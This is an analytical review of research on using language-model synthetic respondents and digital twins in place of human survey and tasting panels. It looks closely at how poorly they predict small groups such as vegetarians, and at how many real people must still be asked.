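Pew Research Center also found exaggeration when it built synthetic versions of its own survey panellists. Pew gave a model each person's traits and earlier answers, then had the model complete new questionnaires as that person. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the results were a poor estimate of public opinion and were especially prone to error for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), a chapter of the same report, adds that the synthetic respondents tended to overstate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal. Pew has a stake in the question because its reputation rests on interviewing people, but it also has unusually good data for answering it.

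A November 2026 audit, *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026), came to the opposite conclusion about group differences. It tested 11 open models on two surveys of Americans, one about economic inequality and one about national identity, and looked at pairs of groups whose real answers clearly differed, by at least five percentage points. In the typical model, the differences were only about a fifth of their real size. For example, Black respondents were 20 points less likely than White respondents to say that reducing inequality should not be a government priority, but seven of the 11 models put the two groups within five points of each other.

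Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers collect the answers. Suppose a model gives a 55% chance that a vegetarian would buy a product and a 45% chance that an omnivore would. If a researcher averages the probabilities for each group, as the audit did, the gap is 10 points. If the model instead gives one answer per person and always chooses the more likely one, every vegetarian buys the product, no omnivore does, and the gap is 100 points. Wang, Shan and Ku warn that drawing a single answer, as Pew did, can turn a common attitude into near-unanimity. This doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Chen and colleagues still found exaggeration when models gave percentages.

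The choice of comparisons also matters. The audit measured the size of differences only where real ones existed, so it could not count cases where a model predicted a difference that didn't exist. Chen and colleagues included questions on which groups hardly differed, where a model can err only by exaggerating the difference. Both findings could be true of the same model, which might miss a real difference between vegans and omnivores on one product and predict a false one on another.

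### What the model takes from a description

The audit also shows which details a model uses. Each prompt included eight of a respondent's earlier answers, and the researchers added either nothing more or a profile. The profile described the respondent, using their 15 recorded traits, or it described another respondent, a stranger from the census, or an invented person. The researchers counted how many real group differences the typical model reproduced in the inequality survey.

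| Added to the eight earlier answers | Differences reproduced |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23% |
| The respondent's own profile | 42% |
| Another respondent's profile | 12% |
| A census profile | 13% |
| An invented profile | 18% |

A conventional statistical program trained on other people's answers to the same questions reproduced 82% of the respondents' answers from their profiles. The best language models reproduced about 60%. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family, so some of the gap may disappear as models improve.

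A correct profile clearly helped models compare groups. It helped little in predicting individuals, reducing the typical model's error by 3% in one survey and 1% in the other. In most models, someone else's profile worked about as well as the right one for estimating the whole population's preferences. A company whose population estimates improved after it added profiles to its prompts therefore could not conclude that the model had used the information in them.

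Swapping the profiles also showed that the group differences in the model's answers came mostly from the profile label, even though the model also had eight of each person's real answers. People earning at least $100,000 were 45 points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks or similar investments outside a retirement account. When the researchers gave simulated respondents other people's profiles, those labelled as high earners were 51 points more likely to own such investments than those labelled as middle earners. The gap was only 2 points when the same simulated respondents were grouped by their actual incomes.

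A description of a person is a good guide to whether they own stocks. The typical model reproduced 76% of the differences in people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, but only 22% of the differences in their attitudes. The statistical program reproduced 92% of the differences in circumstances and 77% of those in attitudes, so these traits do predict attitudes, though somewhat less well than circumstances.

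Models sometimes reversed the differences between groups. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for ensuring an adequate income in retirement, but seven of the 11 models, when given each person's religion, predicted that atheists would be more likely to say so. Such errors affected religious and ethnic differences most, which fits the earlier finding that religion remains difficult for newer models.

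The most practical result for a food company may be that models reproduce much less of the difference between groups when the profile leaves out the trait that defines them. When the researchers removed religion and four other traits, the share of religious differences that the typical model reproduced fell from 23% to 13%. The same would probably be true of diet. The simulated shoppers in the personal care study had an age, income and region but no diet, so a company that reused such profiles for food would be unlikely to find out what vegans think. Adding traits indiscriminately can also hurt, because invented profiles with nine details gave worse population estimates than no profile.

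### Long interviews and hundreds of survey answers

If labels are the problem, a fuller description of the person might solve it. Park and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and views. The researchers then put each transcript into a prompt and had GPT-4o answer the General Social Survey as that person.

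These simulated people, which the paper calls agents, gave the same answer as the real person 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 81% of the time. The paper's headline figure, 85%, is 69 divided by 81. Agents that knew only the person's demographic traits scored 71% on the same measure.

The interviews also narrowed the gaps in accuracy between groups. The gap between the political groups that the agents predicted best and worst fell from about 12 percentage points with demographic traits alone to about 8 with interviews. The gap between racial groups fell from 3.3 to 2.1 points. This is the best evidence that richer descriptions can help with groups a model predicts poorly, though the gaps did not close. The interviews did not significantly improve predictions of how people behaved in economic games, such as deciding how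 much money to share with a stranger.

Peng and colleagues report a much less favorable result in *Digital Twins Are Funhouse Mirrors* (2026), first released in 2025. They built digital twins, models prompted to act as particular people, from each participant's answers to more than 500 survey questions. They then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. The twins were about 75% accurate, no better than versions given only demographic traits. Personal details did raise the correlation between a twin's answers and the real person's, but only to about 0.2, which means the twins' answers would account for about 4% of the variation between people.

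An accuracy of 75% and a correlation of 0.2 can describe the same twins because they measure different things. On a rating scale, one can define accuracy as 1 minus the average error as a fraction of the scale's length. Correlation measures whether the twins of people who gave higher ratings also gave higher ratings. Suppose five people rate a lentil loaf 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on a scale from 1 to 7.

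| Twins' ratings | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 80% | None |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 67% | 1.0 |

The first set of twins gives everyone the average rating, which is quite accurate but doesn't show who likes the loaf. The second set ranks everyone correctly but makes the loaf seem much less popular than it is. A company deciding who should get a coupon would want the second set, while one deciding whether to sell the loaf would prefer the first.

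The two studies also differ in scoring and subject matter. Park and colleagues divided their score by how consistent people were in their own answers, which raises it. Their interviews covered the kind of subjects the General Social Survey asks about, whereas many of the 19 later studies presented people with something new. Comparing the 85% with the 0.2 therefore can't show that interviews are better than survey answers. To show that, researchers would have to build both kinds of twin for the same people and test them on the same questions.

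Models often seem to do worse on new subjects. Morris, Leff and Enns report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that one simulated poll came within 2.1 points of a real one on approval of President Trump but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. They work with Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, so they have an interest in this result. Still, it fits Maier and colleagues' view that models do best on subjects people have already discussed at length.

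Twins whose answers correlate weakly with those of individuals may still rank products well. If their errors go in different directions, they will partly cancel out in the average, and a company may only need to know which of two loaves is more popular. But errors that come from a stereotype of the group go in the same direction, so adding more twins won't remove them. Interviews also weaken the economic case for twins, because a company that has found 100 vegans willing to talk for two hours could have them taste the lentil loaf instead, although it could reuse the transcripts for later products.

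### Answering as a vegan

A model given a vegan persona should apply rules about ingredients well, since a great deal of text explains what vegans avoid. It can reject a pesto made with Parmesan, or a stew that contains Worcestershire sauce, which is often made with anchovies. The label nearly determines these answers, as it did for the differences in circumstances that the audited models mostly got right. A list of forbidden ingredients would give many of the same answers and be easier to check.

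A model can also make errors by applying dietary rules too strictly. Many self-described vegetarians eat some meat, so a model that assumes they never do will mispredict what many of them order. A prompt that describes what the person eats should work better than one that gives only the label "vegetarian".

When both dishes are vegan, the rules of veganism don't help predict which one a vegan will choose, and telling the model that the person is vegan could even make its prediction worse. If the model has learned from non-vegans that vegans care above all about health, it may favour the kale salad over the vegan burger and chips. But in YouGov's restaurant data, more vegans and vegetarians cited value for money than a healthy menu. It is a guess that models make this mistake with food. Researchers could test it with Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson's method, by asking omnivores to guess what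 vegans would choose and checking whether the model's answers are closer to those guesses or to vegans' own choices.

A careless test could hide this weakness. Suppose a company checks its vegan persona on 100 pairs of dishes, and in 70 of them only one dish is vegan. The model gets all 70 right by picking the vegan dish, then guesses on the other 30 and gets 15 right. It scores 85% without showing any knowledge of vegans' tastes beyond that rule. Wang, Shan and Ku make the same criticism of synthetic surveys in general, because researchers often validate them by checking for well-known group differences that a model can reproduce from labels alone.

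The closest thing to a direct test is a study of plant-based meat described in *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026). Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr gave the same survey on meat alternatives, in three weekly waves, to people recruited online and to synthetic respondents from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The study included 21 synthetic datasets and 123 survey variables. The researchers compared three ways of creating the synthetic respondents: all at once from a single prompt, one after another, or by first writing a varied set of personas and then expanding it into a larger sample.

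The personas made the results much more repeatable. The rate at which results held up from one wave to the next rose from 0.59 with the single prompt to 0.86 with the varied personas, almost the same as the 0.87 for people. But better personas improved agreement with people's answers much less, and that agreement averaged below 0.50 in nearly all the synthetic conditions. A company that repeated its synthetic survey to check the result would have gotten the same wrong answer again. Opinions of the products, which are mostly what a developer wants to know, were also less stable than basic preferences and demographic traits.

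That survey compared whole samples, so it does not show how well a model answers as a vegan. A direct test would compare vegans' ratings of several vegan dishes with three rankings from the model, one prompted as a vegan, one as an omnivore and one with no description. The vegan prompt would be worth using only if its ranking came closer to the vegans' ratings than the other two did.

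## When errors about a small group change a product decision

A language model can be wrong about vegetarians' tastes without leading its user to a worse decision. If vegetarians are 5% of a burger chain's customers and the chain is choosing between two beef burgers, a bad prediction of their tastes will hardly affect the choice. Most of the studies so far measured accuracy without having anyone use the predictions to make a decision, so they cannot show when an error matters. The third experiment by Thomas and colleagues is more useful here, because people ordered from menus that models had helped design.

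### The menu experiment

The researchers started with 36 dishes based on popular orders from British delivery apps, 17 of them vegetarian or vegan. They told models to revise the menu so that the emissions from people's orders would fall by at least 75% while diners stayed as satisfied as before. o1-preview responded with a menu that was entirely vegetarian. (The paper reports the same of the other models, but the Gemini menu it prints still includes steak.)

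They then gave the models a smaller part of the job:

1. The model wrote 20 new vegetarian or vegan dishes, which made 56 candidates together with the original 36.
2. The model rated each candidate's appeal to American omnivores from 1 to 10.
3. An optimiser, a conventional program that searches for the best combination, picked the 36 dishes with the highest total rating plus a bonus for variety. Its menu had to cut expected emissions by 75% and use no more animals than the original. Without the second limit, it could simply replace beef with chicken, which lowers emissions but kills far more animals.

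To work out expected emissions, the optimiser assumed that people would order the highly rated dishes more often.

The researchers recruited 552 people in the United States and showed each person one of 11 menus, so about 50 people saw each menu. Participants chose a dish and rated their satisfaction with the choices from 1 to 10. Nobody received any food. The table shows the original menu and the six that combined a model with the optimiser. The accuracy figures are pairwise, using orders to determine which dish people preferred.

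| | Accuracy of the model's ratings | Satisfaction | Plant-based orders | Animals killed per kg of food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original menu | – | 8.40 | 20% | 0.08 |
| o1-preview | 56% | 8.44 | 54% | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60% | 7.77 | 58% | 0.12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62% | 7.59 | 31% | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 7.38 | 52% | 0.17 |
| o1-preview, plain ingredient lists | 70% | 7.48 | 36% | 0.18 |
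| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73% | 7.30 | 38% | 0.16 |

After adjusting for participants' diet, age, gender and race, the researchers estimate that the optimised o1-preview menu cut emissions by 79%, and satisfaction was practically the same as with the original. The all-vegetarian menu that o1-preview wrote without the optimiser scored only 6.51. The optimised menu had 26 vegetarian dishes, up from 17 in the original, but kept ten with meat or fish.

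The result is less certain than the headline suggests. With about 50 people per menu, the margin of error on the difference in satisfaction is roughly 0.9 points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate drop. o1-preview's menu was also the best of five, and the other four averaged 7.5. Much of its appeal seems to have come from the dish descriptions. When the researchers kept the dishes but replaced the descriptions with plain lists of ingredients, satisfaction was 7.48 and far fewer people ordered plant-based food.

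It did not come from accurate ratings. o1-preview's ratings predicted orders only 56% of the time, the worst of the five models, and the menus with the most accurate ratings had the least satisfied diners. This may be because orders from an unattractive menu are easier to predict. If the new dishes sound dull, a model only has to guess that people will order the familiar ones. The models also rated dishes from their titles alone, without the descriptions.

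The accuracy figures are rough. Fifty people spread their orders over 36 dishes, and at least half of the scored pairs differed by a single order, so even perfect ratings would have predicted many of them wrongly. The paper reports a sample of 1,225 pairs for most menus, but 36 dishes make only 630 pairs. Fifty participants make 1,225, so someone probably counted people instead of dishes, which would make the results look more statistically certain than they are.

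### How far bad ratings can mislead the optimiser

Thomas and colleagues also give a mathematical guarantee. Suppose that each dish has a true appeal between 0 and 1, and that no rating is off by more than ε. The optimiser picks K dishes to maximise

sum of the ratings + λ × variety

where λ is the weight on variety. The paper proves that the chosen menu's true total falls short of the best possible one by at most 2Kε + 2λD, where D is the highest possible variety score.

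The second part, 2λD, is unnecessary. Variety depends only on which dishes are on the menu, so it is the same in the true and estimated totals. For any menu, the two totals therefore differ by at most Kε. At worst, the optimiser's menu is overrated by Kε and the best menu is underrated by Kε, so the loss is at most 2Kε. The paper's version would allow a loss of 2λD even with perfect ratings, although the optimiser would then find the best menu.

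With 36 dishes and errors of up to 0.1, the tighter bound on the loss is 2 × 36 × 0.1 = 7.2, or 0.2 per dish. The actual loss cannot exceed 4, because any two menus of 36 dishes from 56 candidates share at least 16 dishes, and errors on shared dishes cancel. Both limits depend on ε, the largest error on any dish, which the experiment did not measure.

The proof also assumes that the only limit is the number of dishes, but the limits on emissions and animals depend on the ratings. Suppose a menu has lentils with emissions of 1 and chicken with emissions of 10, and the limit is 6. If the ratings imply that half of diners will order each dish, expected emissions are 5.5 and the menu passes. If 80% actually order the chicken, emissions are 8.2 and exceed the limit. Something similar seems to have happened with the animal limit. The menus from Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama all satisfied it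 according to the models' ratings, but real orders used 1.5 to 2.4 times as many animals as orders from the original menu. These menus had no beef dishes, and many people who wanted meat presumably ordered chicken.

The guarantee may be useless for a small group. The models rated dishes for omnivores, so ε for vegetarians is the largest gap between a dish's omnivore rating and a vegetarian's true liking of it. If that gap is 0.5 for even one dish, the bound of 2Kε is 36, the highest total that 36 dishes could have.

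### What the average satisfaction hides

Only 38 of the 552 participants were vegetarian or vegan, which is three to four per menu. Thomas and colleagues repeated the analysis without them and got similar results, which shows that the menu worked for omnivores. They did not report the vegetarians' and vegans' answers separately, which would have been of little use with so few people per menu.

The average could not have revealed a problem either. If every vegetarian who saw the new menu had given it 1 out of 10 instead of 10, average satisfaction would have fallen by about 0.6 points with 3.5 vegetarians among 50 diners, which is within the margin of error.

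Vegetarians probably liked the o1-preview menu, since it gave them nine more dishes. But the printed menus contain mistakes that only a small group would mind. The o1-preview menu has a "Vegan Meatball Sub" topped with smoked mozzarella. The menu that Gemini wrote without the optimiser has a "vegetarian-friendly" tagliatelle in a sauce made with beef dripping, and Claude's lentil burger comes with bacon. An omnivore might enjoy all three dishes and give the menus high scores. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, and a person who reads the ingredients can catch them without a survey.

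### The wrong people and the wrong answers

An average can also be right when a model is wrong about every group. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, divide a synthetic panel's error into two parts. The panel may contain the wrong mix of people, or it may give the wrong answers for the right people. In the simplest case, with customers sorted into groups, the customers' true average minus the panel's average equals

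sum over groups of (share of customers − share of panel) × customers' answer

plus

sum over groups of share of panel × (customers' answer − panel's answer)

For example, suppose a company wants to know what share of its customers would buy a bean burger.

| | Vegetarians | Omnivores |
|---|---|---|
| Share of customers | 20% | 80% |
| Share of the panel | 5% | 95% |
| Customers who would buy | 60% | 20% |
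| Panel members who would buy | 40% | 25% |

28% of customers would buy the burger, but the panel predicts 25.75%, which is 2.25 points too low. The wrong mix of people lowers the prediction by 6 points (0.15 × 60 − 0.15 × 20). The wrong answers raise it by 3.75 points (0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 20), which offsets most of the first error.

The company can correct the panel's mix by giving vegetarians more weight. The panel then predicts 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 25%, or 28%. A check against total sales would show no error, even though the panel underestimates demand among vegetarians by 20 points and overestimates it among omnivores by 5. If the company used the panel to decide whether to advertise in a vegetarian magazine, it would expect a third fewer buyers there than it would get.

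Before the reweighting, the 20-point error about vegetarians added only one point to the total, because the formula weights each error by the group's share of the panel.

In a synthetic panel, the wrong mix of people is easier to fix than the model's errors about a group. A firm that surveys real people may struggle to find enough vegetarians, while a firm that writes its own personas can add 500 for a few dollars. But all 500 will share any errors the model makes about vegetarians.

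### Checking the answers group by group

To find wrong answers, Tigre and Souto compare people's answers with the model's within each group and calculate a slope:

covariance of real and predicted answers / variance of predicted answers

A slope of 1 means that when the model predicts one person's answer to be 10 points higher than another's, the real answer is 10 points higher on average. With a slope of 0.2, the real answer is only 2 points higher on average. Tigre and Souto treat slopes between 0.5 and 1.5 as acceptable, which they describe as an operational default, not a law. But the slope can still be 1 if a model underrates a dish by two points for every vegetarian, so a company should also compare the average predicted and real answers.

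They applied this to 2,286 participants in the 2016 American National Election Studies (ANES), who had rated their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100. The predictions came from Falcon-40B, an open model that is now quite old. When the researchers grouped people by age, the slopes ranged from 0.80 to 0.98 for the Democratic Party and from 0.61 to 0.76 for the Republican Party, so every age group passed. When they grouped the same people by party, the slopes ranged from about zero to 0.27, and every group failed.

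This is probably because each age group contains both Democrats and Republicans. A model that knows only that Democrats like their own party will predict some of the differences within an age group, but none of the differences among Democrats. The model's averages were also off. Democrats rated the Democratic Party at 73, and the model predicted 55. Republicans rated it at 22, and the model predicted 25. Across everyone, the error was only about 6 points.

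A food company that checked its synthetic panel only by age and income could easily make the same mistake, because the panel might pass just by predicting that vegetarians avoid meat.

*Beyond the Mean* (2026), a study of another survey simulator, shows that the choice of measure matters as well as the choice of group. One agreement score, on which 1 is perfect, was 0.85 for all 1,392 respondents but 0.40 for the 215 conservatives, while the average error was 0.61 for both. The 0.40 is uncertain, as estimates for small groups often are, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.65.

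Tigre and Souto's second dataset, Twin-2K-500, is closer to food shopping. It pairs 2,058 Americans with digital twins built on GPT-4.1 mini. The people and the twins were each asked whether they would buy each of 40 grocery products at a given price. The twins answered yes 43.1% of the time and the people 44.1%. The slopes were between 0.80 and 0.93 for every age, racial and income group. This is one of the better results for synthetic shoppers, though the analysis did not separate people by diet.

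The slopes fell to 0.21–0.28 when the researchers used the twins to study only customers earning at least $75,000, and to 0.16–0.54 for customers under 30. They present this as a warning that a panel that works for everyone may fail for a target group. The warning is sensible, but these figures are poor evidence for it. In the full analysis, the slopes were at least 0.87 in every income group, so the twins of high earners were apparently as good as anyone else's. The drop may come from comparing high earners with a panel that consisted mostly of other people's twins. The errors in the purchase rate were also small, at 1.9 points for high earners and 4 points for customers under 30.

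### Decisions that tolerate the error

Whether an error about a group changes a choice depends on the group's share of sales and on how close the options are. Suppose that a model puts one product three points ahead of another, and that its predictions are right for everyone outside the group. The error about the group reverses the true order only if

group's share of sales × error in the group's preference > 3 points

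| Group's share of sales | Error needed to reverse a three-point lead |
|---|---|
| 5% | 60 points |
| 20% | 15 points |
| 60% | 5 points |

A supermarket choosing a new pasta sauce for all its customers can therefore use a model that predicts vegetarians' preferences poorly. But a group's effect on the decision depends on its share of sales, not its share of the population. If vegetarians are 5% of shoppers but buy a product ten times as often as other people, they account for about 34% of its sales, and an error of 9 points in predicting their preferences is enough to change the decision.

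Even for a plant-based product, errors in predicting vegetarians' preferences will rarely change a decision if the maker mainly wants beef eaters to switch.

Screening many ideas is the safest use of a model's predictions. If a company has a model rank 50 recipes and then has people taste the top ten, a few wrong rankings do little harm. The tasting will expose bad recipes that got through, and although it won't recover good ones that were left out, other good recipes will usually survive if the errors are random. But if the model marks down every vegetarian recipe by a point, the top ten may include none, and the tasting won't reveal the mistake. The company can prevent this by ranking vegetarian recipes separately and reserving a few of the ten places for them.

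A company may also need to know only how the groups rank. In the election data, estimates from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Falcon-40B of how warmly Democrats felt towards their own party differed by up to 35 points, but all three models correctly predicted that Democrats liked the party most and Republicans least. A correct ranking is enough to decide whom to approach first, but not how much stock to make. However, party loyalty is easy to predict, and models often get less obvious rankings wrong.

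### Decisions that do not

When a product sells mainly to one group, errors in predicting that group's preferences can make the product's sales forecast wrong. If vegetarians make up 60% of a bean burger's buyers and the model overestimates their interest by 20 points, the sales forecast is 12 points too high even if everything else is right. The evidence also suggests models are less reliable for narrow groups. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites industry benchmarks in which accuracy falls as the target segment narrows, and Maier and colleagues gave a similar warning about their simulated shoppers.

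Choosing which group to target is risky even in a large market, because the choice depends entirely on differences between groups. Chen and colleagues tested language models on this kind of decision and found that the models often picked the wrong segment. In up to 41% of the cross-cultural cases, the models also predicted differences between segments that did not exist among real people. Some of these errors could be due to chance, because the simulated samples were small, but a marketing team with an equally small panel would have the same problem and might pay for two advertising campaigns when one would be enough.

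Restaurants have a particular reason to care about small minorities because people eat together. If 5% of people are vegetarian and tables of four form at random, about 19% of tables include at least one vegetarian. Vegetarians probably eat together more often than they would by chance, which would lower the figure. Still, if a party avoids restaurants where one member has nothing good to eat, a bad vegetarian menu can lose the restaurant several meat-eaters for each vegetarian. The menu experiment could not have detected this, because each participant was assigned a restaurant and chose alone.

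The size of the group matters least when a mistake is serious for each person affected. Labeling a mozzarella dish as vegan is wrong no matter how few vegans order it, and the same mistake with an allergen could be dangerous. These labels need to be checked however high the average rating is.

One-off decisions are also harder to protect from model errors than repeated ones. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested 16 models, including Claude Fable 5.2, on 961 survey questions. The best model did better than its overall score on three-quarters of the questions, but the worst tenth accounted for half of its squared error. A company screening 50 sauces can tolerate a few large errors, but a company about to build a factory for a single product can't tell from the model's answer whether its question is in the worst tenth.

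Bang and colleagues conclude that a model alone cannot safely replace a survey for a single high-stakes question or for a group with little presence online. For American demographic and political groups, the strongest model was on average about as accurate as asking 27 members of the group. That may be accurate enough for choosing which bean burgers to develop further, but companies normally use about four times as many people to test how well consumers like a finished burger.

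## How many people must still be asked, and which ones

To keep collecting feedback from diverse people, a food company needs to know how many to ask. A panel big enough to represent the public usually includes far too few vegetarians to represent them. To estimate the share of vegetarians who would buy a burger to within 10 percentage points, a company needs to ask about 96 of them. Based on the reductions researchers have measured in surveys, using a language model's answers could lower that number by about a dozen at most.

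### Finding enough vegetarians

If 5% of the public is vegetarian, a random panel of 100 people includes five vegetarians on average, and about one panel in eight includes two or fewer. The usual margin of error for a share is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share and n is the number of people asked. The margin is widest when p is 50%, so researchers normally plan for that. With five people it is about 44 points either way, which means that a result near 50% would fit almost any true figure from 6% to 94%. The formula is only rough for so few people, but no better formula would make five answers informative.

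A margin of error of 10 points requires about 96 vegetarians, and a random sample would need about 1,900 people to include that many. The company can ask 1,900 people about their diet and invite only the vegetarians to the tasting. Recruiting through vegetarian societies or shops would be cheaper, but their members and customers may be stricter or keener than other vegetarians.

Even 96 people are often too few to show which of two products a group prefers. Suppose that 60% of all vegetarians prefer the first of two bean burgers. A tasting with 96 vegetarians has only about a 50% chance of producing a statistically significant preference, and raising that chance to 80% takes about 196 vegetarians. Academic comparisons often use fewer people. Wang and colleagues, in their audit of synthetic respondents, compared groups with as few as 30 valid answers each, which gives a margin of error of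 about 18 percentage points for a group of that size.

If a company deliberately recruits vegetarians, it has to weight their answers to match their real share of the public. Suppose it tests a burger on 96 vegetarians and 100 omnivores, and 70% of the vegetarians and 20% of the omnivores would buy it. The plain average is 44%, but vegetarians are only 5% of the public, so the right figure is 0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 20%, or 22.5%. Weighting also makes the estimate for the whole public less precise. These 196 tasters give only about as much precision as 110 people chosen at random, because nearly all the weight falls on the 100 omnivores.

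Five vegetarians can still help find faults. If half of all vegetarians would object to something in a burger, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the five will. If only one in ten would object, the chance is 41%. A small company can therefore learn a good deal by giving an early recipe to a handful of vegetarians, as long as it doesn't use their answers to estimate what percentage of all vegetarians would object.

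### Combining people's answers with a model's

A company that adds synthetic vegetarians to a survey with too few real ones can get a precise but wrong estimate. In an example from Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, the true share is 40%, but the model's answers average 60%. With a few simulated answers, the confidence interval is wide enough to include the true share. By about 18 answers, it has narrowed around the wrong figure. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, make the general point that generating more answers gives a more precise estimate of the model's average but does not bring that average closer to people's.

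A highly accurate model can also produce misleading results. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly. An analysis that treated those labels as real was off by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when the model's errors are related to what the researcher is studying, for example if it overestimates vegetarians' ratings and underestimates omnivores'.

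Prediction-powered inference is a way of using the model's answers without taking on its bias. The researcher averages the model's answers over a large number of people, then subtracts the model's average error on the smaller number who were also asked:

estimate = average model answer for everyone − average of (model answer − human answer) for the people asked

Suppose a supermarket has records of 10,000 vegetarian customers, and a model predicts that 62% of them would buy a new burger. The supermarket asks 100 of them, chosen at random, whether they would buy it. The model predicted 60% for these 100, but 45% say yes, so the model is 15 points too high. Subtracting 15 points from 62% gives a corrected estimate of 47%.

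Without the model, the supermarket would have estimated 45%. The other two points come from the model's prediction that these 100 customers are slightly less keen than vegetarian customers in general. Its excessive optimism cancels out, so the model only needs to distinguish keener vegetarians from less keen ones.

If it can't, those two points are just noise. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adds a weight, λ, that controls how far to rely on the model:

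estimate = average human answer + λ × (average model answer for everyone − average model answer for the people asked)

In the example, λ = 1 gives 47%, and λ = 0, which ignores the model, gives 45%. The method sets λ from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible.

Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, point out that survey statisticians have long used very similar estimators, with simpler predictions in place of a language model's. They also set out three conditions: the people asked must come from the same population as those whose answers are only predicted, the researcher must know the traits the model uses for everyone in both groups, and the model's training data must not include the answers used for the correction. A company's invented personas would meet the first condition only if they had the same mix of traits as its real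 customers.

### How much a model can save

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive a simple rule for the saving. With many model answers and the best weight, the human sample is worth

1 / (1 − r²)

times its actual size, where r is the correlation between the model's answers and people's.

| Correlation | 100 people are worth | Vegetarians needed for a 10-point margin |
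|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 96 |
| 0.2 | 104 | 92 |
| 0.4 | 119 | 81 |
| 0.6 | 156 | 61 |
| 0.8 | 278 | 35 |

If half of vegetarians would buy a burger, a model that correctly predicts 60% of the buyers and 60% of the non-buyers has a correlation of 0.2, and one that predicts 80% of each has a correlation of 0.6. Peng and colleagues' digital twins also had a correlation of about 0.2. The model helps less if the company has few extra customers to run through it. With only as many extra customers as people asked, the r² reduction is halved, so at r = 0.6, asking 100 people would be as informative as asking 122 without the model, instead of 156.

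The correlation has to hold within the group the company is studying. Across all customers, a model might score 0.6 simply by predicting that vegetarians will buy the bean burger and omnivores won't, but that doesn't help estimate what share of vegetarians will buy it. If the model predicts the same answer for every vegetarian, an extreme form of the flattening that researchers have found, the company must ask as many vegetarians as it would without the model. The reduction in the number of people to ask is therefore smallest for the groups the model predicts least well, which are often the hardest to recruit. A company also can't use a correlation across products, such as the 0.72 that Maier and colleagues found for personal care ideas, because the formula uses the correlation across people judging the same product.

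The method can also do harm in small samples. *PPI++* promises estimates that are never worse than those from people alone, but Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this holds only when the human sample is large. With a small one, the researcher has to estimate λ from the same few answers and may get it badly wrong. For data that follow a bell curve, the model helps only if

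r > 1 / √(n − 2)

For a model to help, the correlation must be above 0.10 with 96 vegetarians, which many models should reach, and above 0.58 with five. A safer version of the method, which chooses λ from one half of the answers and applies it to the other, raises the threshold to 0.15 for 96 people and to 1 for six, so no model could help with a panel of six. Answers about food don't follow a bell curve exactly, but these thresholds are still a warning against relying on a model to make up for having only five vegetarians on a panel.

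The gains in practice have mostly been small. In an experiment on moral dilemmas described by Hullman and colleagues, 100,000 predicted decisions made 10,000 human ones worth at most 11,275. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested the method on American surveys of diet, economics and politics, each time with 100 human answers. Their best result, for diet, made those answers worth about 114. By the formula, both gains correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.35. A related method did better in one setting in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), where it was worth nearly 50% more participants.

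In Krsteski and colleagues' study, the method gave the models little weight, on average about 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for economics and 0.05 for politics. When the researchers set the weight to 1, the estimates became less precise than those from people alone. In the worst case, 100 human answers gave only as much precision as about 27 would have given without the models. The study used GPT-4o mini and three small open models, so a newer model might get a higher weight. But people differ a great deal in how much they like the same burger, and a better model can predict those differences only if they follow from information it has about each person.

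Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher who has collected enough human answers to correct a model would do just as well with those answers alone. A company that tests burgers on omnivores probably would, since it can easily find 14 more of them. The answer is less clear for a group that is expensive to recruit, such as vegans over 65, although the model may also predict their answers less accurately.

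### When a correction for everyone hurts one group

A correction based on the whole population removes the model's average error, which may differ from its error for any particular group. Suppose a model overestimates omnivores' interest in a bean burger by 10 points and underestimates vegetarians' by 20. In a random sample of 95 omnivores and 5 vegetarians, its predictions are 8.5 points too high on average. Lowering every prediction by 8.5 points reduces the error for omnivores to 1.5 points but increases the error for vegetarians to 28.5.

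Krsteski and colleagues found a case of this in the American diet survey, which records everything participants ate in a day. They tuned models on earlier answers, used 100 new answers to correct the estimate of average daily calories, and shifted all the predictions to match the corrected average. The table shows the average error for five of the seven groups they checked, as a percentage of each group's true figure.

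| | Before correction | After correction | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 4.6% | 7.3% | +58.5% |
| Men | 13.9% | 8.7% | −37.1% |
| Non-Hispanic White | 7.9% | 4.4% | −44.7% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 5.8% | 3.5% | −40.4% |
| Mexican American | 7.8% | 4.8% | −37.9% |

The error rose for women and fell for the other six groups. Despite the 58.5% figure for women, the correction still left them with a smaller error than men, and the gap between the sexes shrank from about 9 points to 1.4. It is more worrying that women were half of the sample, because a shared correction that can make predictions worse for half the population offers little protection to the 5% who are vegetarian, whose answers hardly affect it.

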